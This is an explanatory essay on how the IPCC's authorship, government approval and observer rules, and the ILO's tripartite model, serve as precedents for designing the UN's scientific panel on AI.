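# The IPCC and the ILO as precedents for a scientific panel on AI

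## What is a scientific assessment body, and why are the IPCC and the ILO precedents for one on AI?

A scientific assessment body is a group of experts that reviews the research on a matter of public policy and reports what the research shows, how certain the findings are and where researchers disagree. Governments set up such bodies when they need a common account of the facts before they negotiate over what to do. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). One of the newest is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025.

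Anyone designing such a body has to decide who takes part and what powers they have. In the IPCC, scientists write the reports and governments approve the summaries. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency with a different job, gives employers and workers votes alongside governments. These arrangements are nearly opposite, and both have been used for decades.

### Assessment, research, advice and standards

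Assessment authors review existing research and judge how far to trust it, but they do no new experiments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 is an example. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven fields, including the state of AI science, economic effects, security and human rights, and is meant to give UN member states a shared evidence base.

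Original research produces the evidence that assessment bodies weigh. The ILO, for instance, has done case studies of algorithmic management (software that allocates and supervises work) in logistics and healthcare. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists these studies in its directory of AI projects.

Policy advice goes beyond assessment by recommending a course of action. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General announced a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its members had to deliver final recommendations by August 2024 (Canales, McDonald and Barber, *AI Global Governance*, 2024). Standard-setting produces rules or specifications. ITU, the engineers' association IEEE and the International Organization for Standardization are drafting technical standards for AI. The *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 2024) gives explainability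 and robustness as examples of what such standards can require.

*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) traces the practice of separating scientific assessment from rule-making to the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the General Assembly established in 1955. The committee's scientists evaluate sources of radiation, exposures and effects, and other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use the results to shape safety standards. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with preserving the committee's authority for nearly seven decades. Their claim is an interpretation of history rather than a test, but it is plausible because opponents of the rules have a reason to attack the science when scientists also write the rules.

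Assessment is harder to separate from advice. IPCC authors aim to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and Mahony argues in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that they have to keep renegotiating that boundary as the science and the politics change. Even choosing which policy options to compare can sway a reader towards one of them.

### The two institutions

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its first mandate went well beyond assessment. Hughes recounts in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* that it included recommendations on how to respond to climate change and elements for a possible treaty. In 1990 the UN General Assembly gave the treaty work to a separate negotiating committee, and the IPCC continued to supply the science. It now has 195 member governments and three working groups, on the physical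 science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. Unpaid authors completed six full assessments between 1990 and 2023, and a seventh is under way. The first assessment was the basis for the negotiations that produced the UN climate convention of 1992. *A Model at Its Limits* acknowledges that opinion on the IPCC's record is divided.

The ILO dates from the 1919 peace conference after the First World War and has 187 member states. Digital Watch's *International Labour Organization* describes how governments, employers and workers together draft and adopt international labour standards and monitor how states apply them. This arrangement is called tripartism. When the ILO received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1969, its Director-General, David Morse, called tripartism the "most daring and the most valuable innovation" of the peace conference (quoted in *The International Labour Organisation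 and the Future of Work*).

The ILO, which sets labour standards, offers the designers of an AI panel a model for giving organised interests outside government a formal share in decisions. It is not a scientific assessment body, so they cannot learn from it how to weigh evidence. In April 2026, for example, an ILO meeting of government, employer and worker representatives spent five days on AI in manufacturing and adopted joint conclusions recommending measures for decent work and productivity. The ILO described the conclusions as the first of their kind. Their authority comes from the agreement of three groups with opposed interests, whereas the authority of a scientific assessment has to come from the evidence and the people who judged it.

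### What a participant may do

Diplomats and campaigners often ask for "participation" or "involvement" in a body without saying which right they mean. There are at least seven, here from the weakest to the strongest:

1. **Attend:** sit in the meetings and follow the discussion.
2. **Speak:** address the meeting.
3. **Nominate experts:** put forward names for the group that writes the report, from which somebody else selects.
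4. **Comment on drafts:** send the authors written criticism, which they may accept or reject.
5. **Propose text:** put specific wording before those who decide, so that they have to deal with it.
6. **Vote:** have a share in the decision that counts towards the result.
7. **Veto:** block a decision alone.

Existing bodies assign these rights in different ways. The IPCC's observer organisations cannot vote, but they can nominate authors and comment on drafts, according to Hughes. In the International Civil Aviation Organization, companies can give their views on standards that they will later have to obey, but only states vote, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination. The board of the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, weights votes on strategic matters by financial contribution.

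IPCC governments decide by consensus, which means they adopt a decision without a vote and only when no member sustains an objection. Each government therefore has something close to a veto, although Hughes notes that the rules also allow differing views to be recorded when consensus cannot be reached.

The list is ordered by formal control over the outcome, which can differ from actual influence. Whoever selects the authors may shape a report more than anyone who votes on its summary. A company with the only data on how people use its AI system could have a lot of influence without any of the seven rights.

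### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Such bodies are usually judged on their salience, credibility and legitimacy. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) derived these criteria in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* from case studies of water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. The journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) made the criteria widely known, and researchers have since applied a version of them elsewhere, for example in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*.

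*Credibility* is whether a user believes that the information meets scientific standards. Few ministers can check the science, so they go by signs such as who took part and whether interests appear to have decided the result. *Relevance*, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is whether the information bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time for it. *Legitimacy* is whether the user regards the process as fair, unbiased and attentive to their concerns. Each is a judgement by a particular audience, so one government may find a report credible while another finds it suspect.

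Cash and colleagues argue that a body has to reach some minimum on all three at once, and with several audiences, though they do not claim to know where that minimum lies. They give examples of bodies that fell short. The scientists behind the Global Biodiversity Assessment pursued questions that held little interest for their main audience, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention, who largely ignored the result. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that too few scientists and perspectives came from their part of the world. In a later case, more than 400 experts worked on the international assessment of agricultural science of 2005 to 2008, but the United States, Canada and Australia rejected its final report. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policy positions.

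Designing such a body is difficult because a measure that raises one quality can lower another. If officials help to choose the questions, the answers will probably be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. If the scientists exclude officials, that suspicion fades, but the report is less likely to address a decision anyone has to take. Wider participation makes the process fairer, but it can also shift the framing away from what a given audience needed, or bring in people whom others do not accept. However, Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to improve one quality can strengthen another.

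UNU-CPR's more recent *Designing Next-Generation Science-Policy Interfaces* (2025) appears to contradict them. It summarises a workshop that the UN University's policy research centre held in October 2025, and records the view that closer involvement of states can *increase* credibility as well as legitimacy, while slowing the work. Both positions can be right, because credibility depends on the reader. A ministry may trust a text more because its own delegates went through it, while a researcher may trust it less for the same reason.

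The loss of speed matters more for AI than for most subjects. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years, while the UN AI panel has to report every year. Oweke, who earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns that too much government involvement compromises the science, while complete isolation leaves policymakers with findings they cannot use. A report on AI also risks describing systems nobody uses any more, even if its procedure is impeccable.

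### The idea of an "IPCC for AI"

The first government plan for such a body came from Canada and France. On 7 June 2018, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron called in a joint statement for an international study group on AI, with experts from government, industry and civil society, as Mila's *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* reports. That December, the two governments presented a mandate for the group, by then called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

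Under the mandate published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would combine assessment with policy advice. It would produce reports and assessments at its members' request, "support and guide" the adoption of AI in line with human rights, and convene other initiatives. The mandate listed scientists, industry, civil society and governments as participants but did not specify which of them would have final authority over a report.

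The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized this breadth. It argued that the IPCC model suits climate science because there is an objective truth to find, but that no panel can settle ethical questions about AI or decide how much economic disruption a country should accept. This is a fair objection to the 2018 mandate, which included guidance on values. It is weaker against a body that only assesses evidence on questions of fact, such as how often a system fails or how employment changes where firms adopt it, even if the answers are unsettled.

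The project became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) count the expert reports of its working group on responsible AI among the early efforts to build consensus on the technology's opportunities and risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggested a different role for the Partnership, as one possible base for an intergovernmental regulatory agency. The Partnership does not seem to have become an IPCC for AI, since many people were asking for one in 2023.

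In May 2023 Bak-Coleman and colleagues called in *Nature* for an IPCC-like body on digital technology. In July Ho and colleagues proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI to establish a scientific position on advanced systems. They kept it separate from three other proposed institutions, which would set standards, spread access to AI and conduct safety research. This division of labour is much like the one described above. Several members of Ho's group worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the idea had support inside the companies whose products the commission would assess. Another member, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN AI panel.

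Ho and colleagues foresaw two problems: the commission's work could be politicised, and research on advanced AI was limited. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading AI research conference take on some of this work, suggests a third problem, that AI researchers have little practice reaching consensus because, until recently, little depended on it.

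The UN then took up the idea. In December 2023 the interim report of its High-Level Advisory Body included regular, independent and expert-led assessment among the functions that international AI governance needs. In September 2024 UN member states committed to an international scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relays advice from the policy researchers Pouget and Dennis that the panel should cover benefits as well as risks, to interest as many states as possible, and should involve policymakers as the IPCC does. The General Assembly followed the first suggestion but, contrary to the second, made the panel independent of governments. UNU-CPR attributes this independence to a wish to let the panel work quickly and to shield its findings from politics.

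Enthusiasm for the IPCC model has since cooled somewhat. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still found it appealing, but the paper warns that decision by consensus has exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates of risk, and that AI developers will probably have similar motives.

Very few authors cite the ILO as a model for AI. Canales and colleagues did not include it among the seventeen existing or proposed mechanisms they reviewed, which ranged from the IPCC to the World Trade Organization's dispute system. Ho and colleagues do not list it among the precedents for their four institutions either. The main exception is the UN white paper of 2024, which mentions the ILO as an example of inclusive rule-making because trade unions and employers' organisations there share decisions "on an equal footing with governments".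 At the World Health Organization, by contrast, the paper says that staff collect technical input from companies, pass it through a group of experts and leave the decision to states.

The ILO is worth examining as a precedent because companies hold much of the knowledge about AI, although its neglect is understandable if the panel would only weigh evidence. According to Stanford figures reproduced in the white paper, industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022 and universities produced three. Earlier panels dealt mainly with academic and public-sector science, as Velasco and colleagues observe, and never fully had to work out how to draw on private expertise while controlling conflicts of interest. An AI panel must do so, and the companies it depends on for evidence will probably ask for some of the seven rights in return.

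## Who writes an IPCC report, and who can change its text?

Four groups work on an IPCC report. Governments commission it and approve its summary, elected scientists choose the authors, the authors write the text and are responsible for it, and outside experts criticise the drafts. The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013), which is Appendix A to the principles governing the panel's work, sets out the rules. Governments have most of their power at the beginning and the end of the process, and can only comment in between.

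A full assessment has one volume from each of the three working groups and a Synthesis Report that combines them. Each volume contains chapters that together often run to more than a thousand pages, a Technical Summary, and a Summary for Policymakers of about 30 pages. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, notes that authors expect only reviewers, colleagues and students to read a whole chapter. Ministers, journalists and negotiators use the Summary for Policymakers, so governments argue mainly over its text.

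### From the outline to the final draft

The plenary, where all member governments meet, elects the scientists who lead an assessment, and they serve on the Bureau for one cycle. The Bureau had 31 members in 2014, according to *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. Each working group also has its own bureau, made up of its co-chairs and vice-chairs.

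A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate the participants, and the working group's bureau selects them. The plenary then decides whether to commission the report and, if so, settles its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments can therefore influence the content years before there is any text. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* reports that some governments have opposed the words "fossil fuel" at this stage. The schedule can be just as contentious. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* (2025) describes a meeting in Hangzhou where governments left the schedule for the seventh assessment undecided.

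Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The working group's bureau chooses among them, and may also pick people nobody nominated if their publications qualify them. It must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of people with and without IPCC experience. Each team should have at least one member from a developing country, and normally two or more. The bureau reports to the plenary on how it chose, but governments do not control individual appointments.

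For the sixth assessment, the IPCC chose 721 experts from 90 countries out of 2,858 nominations, according to *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026). About 80% of the people who wrote that assessment's volume on mitigation (cutting emissions) worked at universities or research institutes. Another 6% worked for companies, including Saudi Aramco, Chevron and Toyota. Oil company employees can therefore help write an IPCC report, but only if the scientists in the bureau select them.

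Coordinating lead authors manage a chapter, lead authors write it, and contributing authors supply text or data on particular points. Lead authors must describe any minority view with significant scientific support and give the arguments for it.

Three rounds of review follow. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks and for at least six. Governments receive this draft for information. Experts and governments then have at least eight weeks to review the second draft and a draft of the Summary for Policymakers, and each government has to send a single integrated set of comments. After the authors have written the final draft, governments alone comment on the summary again, for at least eight weeks. Unless the plenary uses its power to change any of these periods, the three rounds take at least 22 weeks. Review alone would then take about five of the twelve months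 that the UN AI panel has for each report.

Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website. Anyone can then check what a government asked for in its written comments and what the authors did about it.

### Review editors and the language of uncertainty

Authors who judge criticism of their own text may be tempted to dismiss it, so the IPCC appoints review editors, normally two to four for each chapter. They usually include a member of the working group's bureau and an independent expert, and none of them may be an author or reviewer of the material they oversee. They make sure that the authors properly consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies. If a significant scientific disagreement remains, they must ensure that an annex describes it. They also report in writing to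 the governments' session. However, they cannot overrule the lead authors, who remain responsible for the final text.

Authors also have to use a fixed vocabulary, called calibrated uncertainty language, to state how sure they are of their findings. The *confidence* scale runs from very low to very high and depends on how strong the evidence is and how far the studies agree. The *likelihood* scale is for findings to which the authors can attach a probability. It runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%) to "virtually certain" (at least 99%), with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The vocabulary lets readers compare findings from different chapters. Because the terms are defined, a delegate who gets "very" struck from "very likely" changes the finding, lowering its minimum probability from 90% to 66%.

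### Acceptance, adoption and approval

Governments endorse different parts of an IPCC report in different ways. The IPCC has a separate term for each kind of endorsement, defined by how closely governments go through the text.

| Part of the report | Procedure | What governments do | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters and Technical Summary of a working group's volume | Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing it line by line | Working group session |
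| Summary for Policymakers of that volume | Approval | Discuss and agree every line | Working group session |
| Longer part of the Synthesis Report | Adoption | Discuss and agree the text section by section, about a page at a time | Plenary |
| Summary for Policymakers of the Synthesis Report | Approval | Discuss and agree every line | Plenary |

The plenary may not reopen a summary that a working group has approved, because all governments can attend the working group's session. It notes any substantial disagreements and formally accepts the summary. Lead authors remain responsible for their chapters, and the cover must describe the volume as accepted by governments "but not approved in detail".

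Approval also means that the summary is consistent with the chapters. According to a fact sheet the IPCC revised in 2024, the authors may still change the chapters after acceptance where necessary for consistency with the summary, and the IPCC identifies these changes in writing. Delegates cannot rewrite a chapter during the session, but wording they obtain in the summary may lead the authors to edit the chapter.

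After publication, the text can change only to correct an error that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. New research or a difference of opinion does not justify a change. Anyone may report an error. The working group's current co-chairs and bureau handle the claim with the chapter's authors, and they bring in independent experts if they cannot agree. Governments as such have no part in these decisions.

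### Inside an approval session

The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting the Summary for Policymakers, usually with two authors from each chapter. Hughes found that 60% of the drafting authors in the fifth and sixth assessments came from 14 countries, and about a third came from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. The drafting team has roughly two weeks to revise the draft after the last written comments. Governments then meet for about five days to approve it, and most of these approval sessions run through the final night.

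The text appears on a screen, with the passage under discussion highlighted. Its authors sit on the podium beside the chair and explain the evidence. A delegate who objects to a sentence asks to speak, explains the problem and, if the chair insists, proposes other words. The authors say whether those words fit the chapter and, if they don't, look for a version that does.

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the mitigation summary of the IPCC's fifth assessment, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded the debate. The United States wanted to add that gases other than carbon dioxide made up about 25% of cumulative greenhouse gas emissions since 1970. An author answered that researchers had not calculated cumulative emissions of those gases to the same degree, and that the literature did not support a percentage without a stated period and metric. After informal talks, governments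 agreed on a sentence the authors could defend, which said that those gases had made up about 25% of *annual* emissions since 1970.

The other exchange concerned a sentence that attributed about 75% of the growth in annual emissions between 2000 and 2010 to energy supply and industry. Saudi Arabia, supported by Qatar and Egypt, objected to the focus on these two sectors. Britain, Germany and others defended the sentence as one of the clearest in the summary. A small group then produced a replacement that attributed 47% of the growth to energy supply, 30% to industry, 11% to transport and 3% to buildings. The new sentence is harder to quote but more informative, and the two sectors still account for 77%.

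If only a few delegations remain dissatisfied, the chair sends them to talk informally with the authors in a *huddle* at the back of the room or in a corridor. For a wider dispute, the chair sets up a *contact group*, a scheduled meeting in a separate room. Two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, lead it and must stay neutral. The authors explain and redraft the text until the group has wording to take back to the full session, which may still refuse it.

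A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If objections persist, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or agree to delete the passage. De Pryck observes that delegations are reluctant to be named in a footnote. According to Hughes, Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection at a 1995 session because it would have been the only country named in a footnote.

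Governments would find it hard to approve a sentence that contradicts the chapters. The formal rules give modest protection. The summary has to be consistent with the chapters, and governments should consult the coordinating lead authors to ensure that it is. In practice the authors judge each proposed change, and De Pryck notes that a change made without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors can also threaten to resign. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the Synthesis Report. John Broome, a philosopher among the authors, recalled that delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors made this threat.

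These protections are much weaker against omission, because a summary can leave out an inconvenient finding and still be consistent with the chapters. Findings may even be left out before the session. Authors and Bureau members use the written comments to predict which statements a government will reject, and De Pryck warns that this can lead them to censor themselves.

### What approval does to the text

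Earlier evidence on approval came mostly from participants' anecdotes. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the draft that governments reviewed with the final version for each of the eight summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew, by between 17% and 53%. The average summary in the fifth assessment went from 8,309 words to 10,518, excluding figures and tables.

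They then classified every revision in one of the eight, the 2014 summary on impacts and adaptation. There were 886. The authors had made 598 of them before the session, in reply to written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. Mach and colleagues assigned two purposes to each revision, from a list of eleven. The main differences were these:

| Purpose of the revision | Share before the session | Share during the session |
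|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Comprehensiveness, such as added examples | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

The session produced a third of the revisions but 46% of the added length. Delegates seem to have obtained examples and policy implications that the authors had not added in response to written comments.

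Several politically sensitive passages also grew. In the summary on physical science, the text on the apparent pause in warming went from 54 words to 128, and in the summary on impacts, the findings on global economic losses went from 113 to 259. But where governments failed to agree, passages were cut heavily or removed. The section on international cooperation in the mitigation summary shrank from 677 words to 233, and a 156-word box on the objective of the UN climate convention was dropped from the Synthesis Report.

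The study is good evidence that governments do more than strip content from a summary, but weaker evidence that they improve it. The researchers coded the purposes of revisions in only one summary, and one of the four researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced it. A revision's purpose also doesn't show whether it made a claim stronger or weaker. Greater length can also do harm. The mitigation summary of the sixth assessment grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make its messages harder to pass on.

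Some governments have far more influence than others. Hughes counted the interventions that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded when governments approved the three working group summaries of the sixth assessment. The European Union and its members made 24% of them, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. About a hundred governments attend an approval session, but Hughes estimates that only some 30 take part regularly. Most countries that have attended the approval of a Synthesis Report sent one delegate on average, and one person cannot attend two contact groups at once.

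The written comments show a similar imbalance. Governments sent 4,954 comments on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. Crippa and Bayer found that IPCC authors incorporated about 31% of the comments they analysed, and that about 8% led to a deletion. A government's comment was more likely to succeed when more of the passage's authors worked in that country. Crippa and Bayer attribute this to career incentives, such as appointments and research money, rather than direct pressure.

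I would treat that explanation with some caution.

A country with strong energy researchers tends to supply authors for the energy chapter and to write well-informed comments on it. When Crippa and Bayer showed IPCC authors comments under randomly assigned nationalities, the authors did not favour comments attributed to their own governments. Crippa and Bayer note that in the real process, unlike in the experiment, authors decide as a team and can justify a decision by pointing to the underlying report.

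### The emissions figures deleted in 2014

One of the best-documented deletions also happened at the Berlin session. The draft summary contained figures showing the emissions of each of the World Bank's four country income groups, from low to high. Many delegations objected, and a contact group discussed the figures over three days.

According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the authors said they had grouped countries by income because it was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, because researchers used it widely, and because four groups kept differences small within each group and large between groups. Opponents, including a number of developing countries, answered that a country's income at one point in time gave a biased picture and did not "capture history", and that the World Bank's categories were irrelevant to climate change. They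 suggested dividing countries into developed and developing, or using the five regions that appeared in the chapters. The authors replied that either division would hide the low-income countries, whose emissions were still small.

Both sides were thinking of the agreement governments would conclude in Paris the following year. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries had taken the lead in cutting emissions. Hughes explains that developed countries wanted to revisit that division by income, while some developing countries with fast-growing emissions wanted to keep it. The authors' grouping was scientifically defensible, but it also helped one side in the negotiations.

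On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section, except in one footnote, and to keep four similar groups. Several countries refused. The co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer then proposed deleting the figures, and governments agreed. Three of the four deleted graphics used income groups, and the other showed carbon dioxide emissions by region. The contact group could not agree on replacement text, so two paragraphs and part of a third were also deleted. One country asked to keep at least the references to the chapters supporting the deleted text. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected, and governments removed two references to chapter sections that used the income groups.

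The deleted material stayed in the chapters, and some of the authors published the deleted figures in *Science*, so specialists could still find the data. But the material no longer appeared in the summary for policymakers, the only part of the volume that governments had agreed line by line. Governments accepted the full volume at the same session, although twelve developing countries registered reservations about it (Raman, 2014, *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report*).

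Carbon Brief reported that Edenhofer said afterwards that the approved summary "remains scientifically credible" because the authors had kept it consistent with the chapters. That is a fair defence of what the summary contains, but a reader still can't learn from it which groups of countries were driving the growth in emissions.

### Does consensus make the findings too cautious?

Critics argue that a text every government must accept will contain only what the most reluctant government can tolerate. De Pryck cites researchers who found that approval can produce "least-common denominator generalities" and others who suspect governments of adding caveats until a statement is too generic to use.

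Governments have pressed for changes to the wording of IPCC reports. In 2007 a lead author reportedly walked out of a session after Chinese and Saudi objections had lowered the stated certainty of a finding, though Hughes notes that accounts differ. During the approval of the 2022 mitigation summary, Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to insert the word "unabated" into sentences about cutting emissions, so that the sentences would cover only emissions that are not captured.

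Also in 2007, China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the statement that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming, but the published summary kept "very likely". In 2021, governments approved text that called the human influence on warming "unequivocal". Mach and colleagues coded the purposes of the changes made to one summary during its approval session. Only 6% of those purposes concerned how heavily a statement was qualified, and the figure does not show whether those changes added or removed caution.

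Governments appear to argue less about how certain the science is than about whom it implicates. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (2025) analyses their interventions on 574 statements in six summaries. Countries' general alignment in UN votes explained 48% of the variation in their positions, and their total emissions explained 13%. The main division was among large emitters who disagreed over how to share the burden, such as the United States and India, rather than between large emitters and the countries most vulnerable to climate change. The 2014 deletion fits this pattern. The charge of excessive caution is therefore fairly weak for the central findings of climate science and much stronger for findings that single out groups of countries or industries. If governments approved an AI assessment line by line, they would probably first try to cut or weaken comparisons between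 countries or their leading developers.

Defenders of approval reply that cautious wording helps secure governments' commitment. Governments that have agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of some scientists. Geden (2025) observes that negotiators in the UN climate talks, who also work by consensus, usually do not question an approved summary. Campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court for a similar reason.

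Governments can still distance themselves from a report after approving its summary. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on warming of 1.5°C, but had the minutes state that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. At the climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report. De Pryck attributes their opposition to concern that others would use the report to demand stronger action. This also supports part of the defenders' case, because these governments would have had little reason to oppose a report that nobody could use against them.

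A more serious difficulty is that approval also lends authority to what a summary leaves out. Governments commit only to the sentences that remain, and they can cite the omissions in their own favour. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* reports that fossil fuel producers successfully lobbied during the approval of the sixth assessment to remove references to the need to phase out fossil fuels. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over the UN climate talks, claimed that there was "no science" behind the demand for a phase-out to keep warming below 1.5°C. A spokesperson later said that the presidency was "quoting the science".

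Authors who took part in the Berlin session disagree about the remedy. David Victor told National Geographic (2014) that intergovernmental bodies working by consensus "are very bad at handling politically difficult topics", and saw no way to fix this. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha defended approval in *Political implications of data presentation*, arguing that it gives governments a share in the result. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier. That would probably help with clarity and examples, which account for many of the changes governments ask for. It might not have saved the emissions figures, because governments had already fought over the same country groups when they approved the report's outline more than four years before Berlin.

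## What may observers do in the IPCC?

Governments and authors settle the text of an IPCC report, but several hundred observer organisations may attend the sessions where they do so. The IPCC (2006) adopted its policy on observers in 2006 and amended it in 2009 and 2012. The policy gives most observers very little power in meetings. They have more influence through their right to nominate authors, which comes from the IPCC's procedures for preparing reports.

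### Who can become an observer

A body may apply for observer status if it is "qualified in matters covered by" the IPCC, whether it is national or international, governmental or non-governmental. The secretariat judges this in light of the principles governing the IPCC's work. The test seems loose, since the observers include Greenpeace, Yale University, the American Psychological Association and OPEC. Applicants must also be non-profit and provide evidence of their non-profit or tax-exempt status. A national organisation must show that it is independent of its government. If it can't, the policy encourages it to join the government's delegation instead.

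UN bodies count as "participating organisations" and need not apply for observer status. An organisation that is already an observer at the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme or the UN climate convention only has to request it, although governments must still accept the organisation. All others must send their statutes, proof of non-profit status and evidence of their competence at least four months before a session.

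The secretariat screens each application, the Bureau reviews it, and the plenary admits the organisation by consensus. One government can therefore keep an applicant out. The Industrial Technology Research Institute in Hsinchu, Taiwan, applied in 2008, and the IPCC's *Admission of Observer Organizations* (2022) notes that governments had still not reached consensus on its application 14 years later.

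NATO applied for observer status in 2021. *Summary of the 57th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Davenport and Hansen, 2022) records that China, Russia and six other countries opposed the application in September 2022. China argued that a military alliance had little to do with climate change. The IPCC's legal officer said that NATO met the threshold, and Britain warned against changing the criteria ad hoc. NATO was still waiting in March 2026, so an organisation can meet every written criterion and still not be admitted.

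The Bureau had reservations about the Gas Exporting Countries Forum, according to the IPCC's *Admission of Observer Organizations* (2025), but a year later the forum was on the list of observers.

Existing observers keep their status for as long as they meet the conditions. The chair may suspend an observer, but the plenary has to ratify the suspension. Because the plenary works by consensus, a hostile government would probably find it much harder to remove an observer than to block a new one.

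The IPCC had 263 observers in March 2026 (IPCC, *Admission of Observer Organizations*, 2026): 190 non-governmental organisations, 37 UN bodies, 35 intergovernmental organisations and the Palestinian Environment Quality Authority, which has its own category. Governments admitted 20 more at that month's session in Bangkok (IPCC, *Decisions adopted by the Panel*, 2026), bringing the total to 283, up from 161 in 2019.

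### What observers may do in the room

Observers may attend the plenary and the plenary-level sessions of the working groups, including those where governments approve a summary line by line. Their status does not entitle them to attend workshops or expert meetings, and the IPCC may close particular meetings during a session. The policy bars them from all Bureau meetings.

The IPCC's *Guidelines for the participation of representatives of observer organizations* (2025), prepared by the secretariat, set out when observers may attend and speak. In plenary, an observer may speak after every government that wants the floor has had it. In a contact group, observers may speak only if time is left at the end, no government objects, and the facilitator allows it. Those presiding over a contact group may close it at any point, and huddles are always closed to ordinary observers. Most observers are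 therefore silent or absent when governments and authors work out compromise wording.

The rule that observers stay silent in contact groups was controversial. In 2022, the draft report of an earlier session stated that observers had been asked to do so "as per the rules". Templeton and colleagues report that Belgium had this phrase removed, because Belgium had objected to the change of practice and the plenary had never approved it. The 2025 guidelines nevertheless contain the rule. The secretariat can apparently narrow what observers do in practice without a change to the policy.

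Observers must not name any government's delegation when they speak, and they may not make recordings. The guidelines also ask them not to disclose what happens in plenary or who said what, whether to journalists or on social media. These limits conflict with one reason the same document gives for having observers, which is that they bring transparency. Some observers give priority to transparency. QUNO (2025), the Quakers' office at the UN, published an account of the October 2025 session in Lima that named 14 of the countries pressing for a different timetable for the seventh assessment. Without such accounts, outsiders would struggle to learn which governments were holding up a decision.

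### What observers may do to the report

Observers have a more useful role before drafting begins, when they nominate authors alongside governments. When the IPCC called for nominations for the seventh assessment in March 2025, candidates nominated by universities went into the same pool as those nominated by governments.

The IPCC's *Observer Organizations* page invites observers to encourage experts to review drafts, but says that these experts take part "in their own name" and not on behalf of the organisation. A scientist employed by Greenpeace can send comments, for instance, but Greenpeace itself cannot. Under the observer policy, the IPCC may likewise invite experts to contribute to the working groups "in their own right". Having experts take part as individuals makes it easier for authors to judge a comment on its evidence, and harder for an organisation to claim that its membership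 or reputation entitles it to a change in the draft.

Observer status hardly matters for review. The American Geophysical Union's web page *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* says that anyone with relevant expertise may register as a reviewer. Reviewers' names and affiliations appear with the published comments. Ordinary observers have no part in the last round, when governments comment on the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers.

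### The European Union and the Holy See

The European Union is an observer too, but since 2012 it has had rights that no other observer has. It may speak in turn among the governments, reply to others and introduce proposals. It may comment on drafts in the government and expert review, and on the final draft of a summary. The guidelines also exempt it from the rule that observers stay silent in contact groups, and allow it to attend closed meetings and huddles. It may not vote or stand for election.

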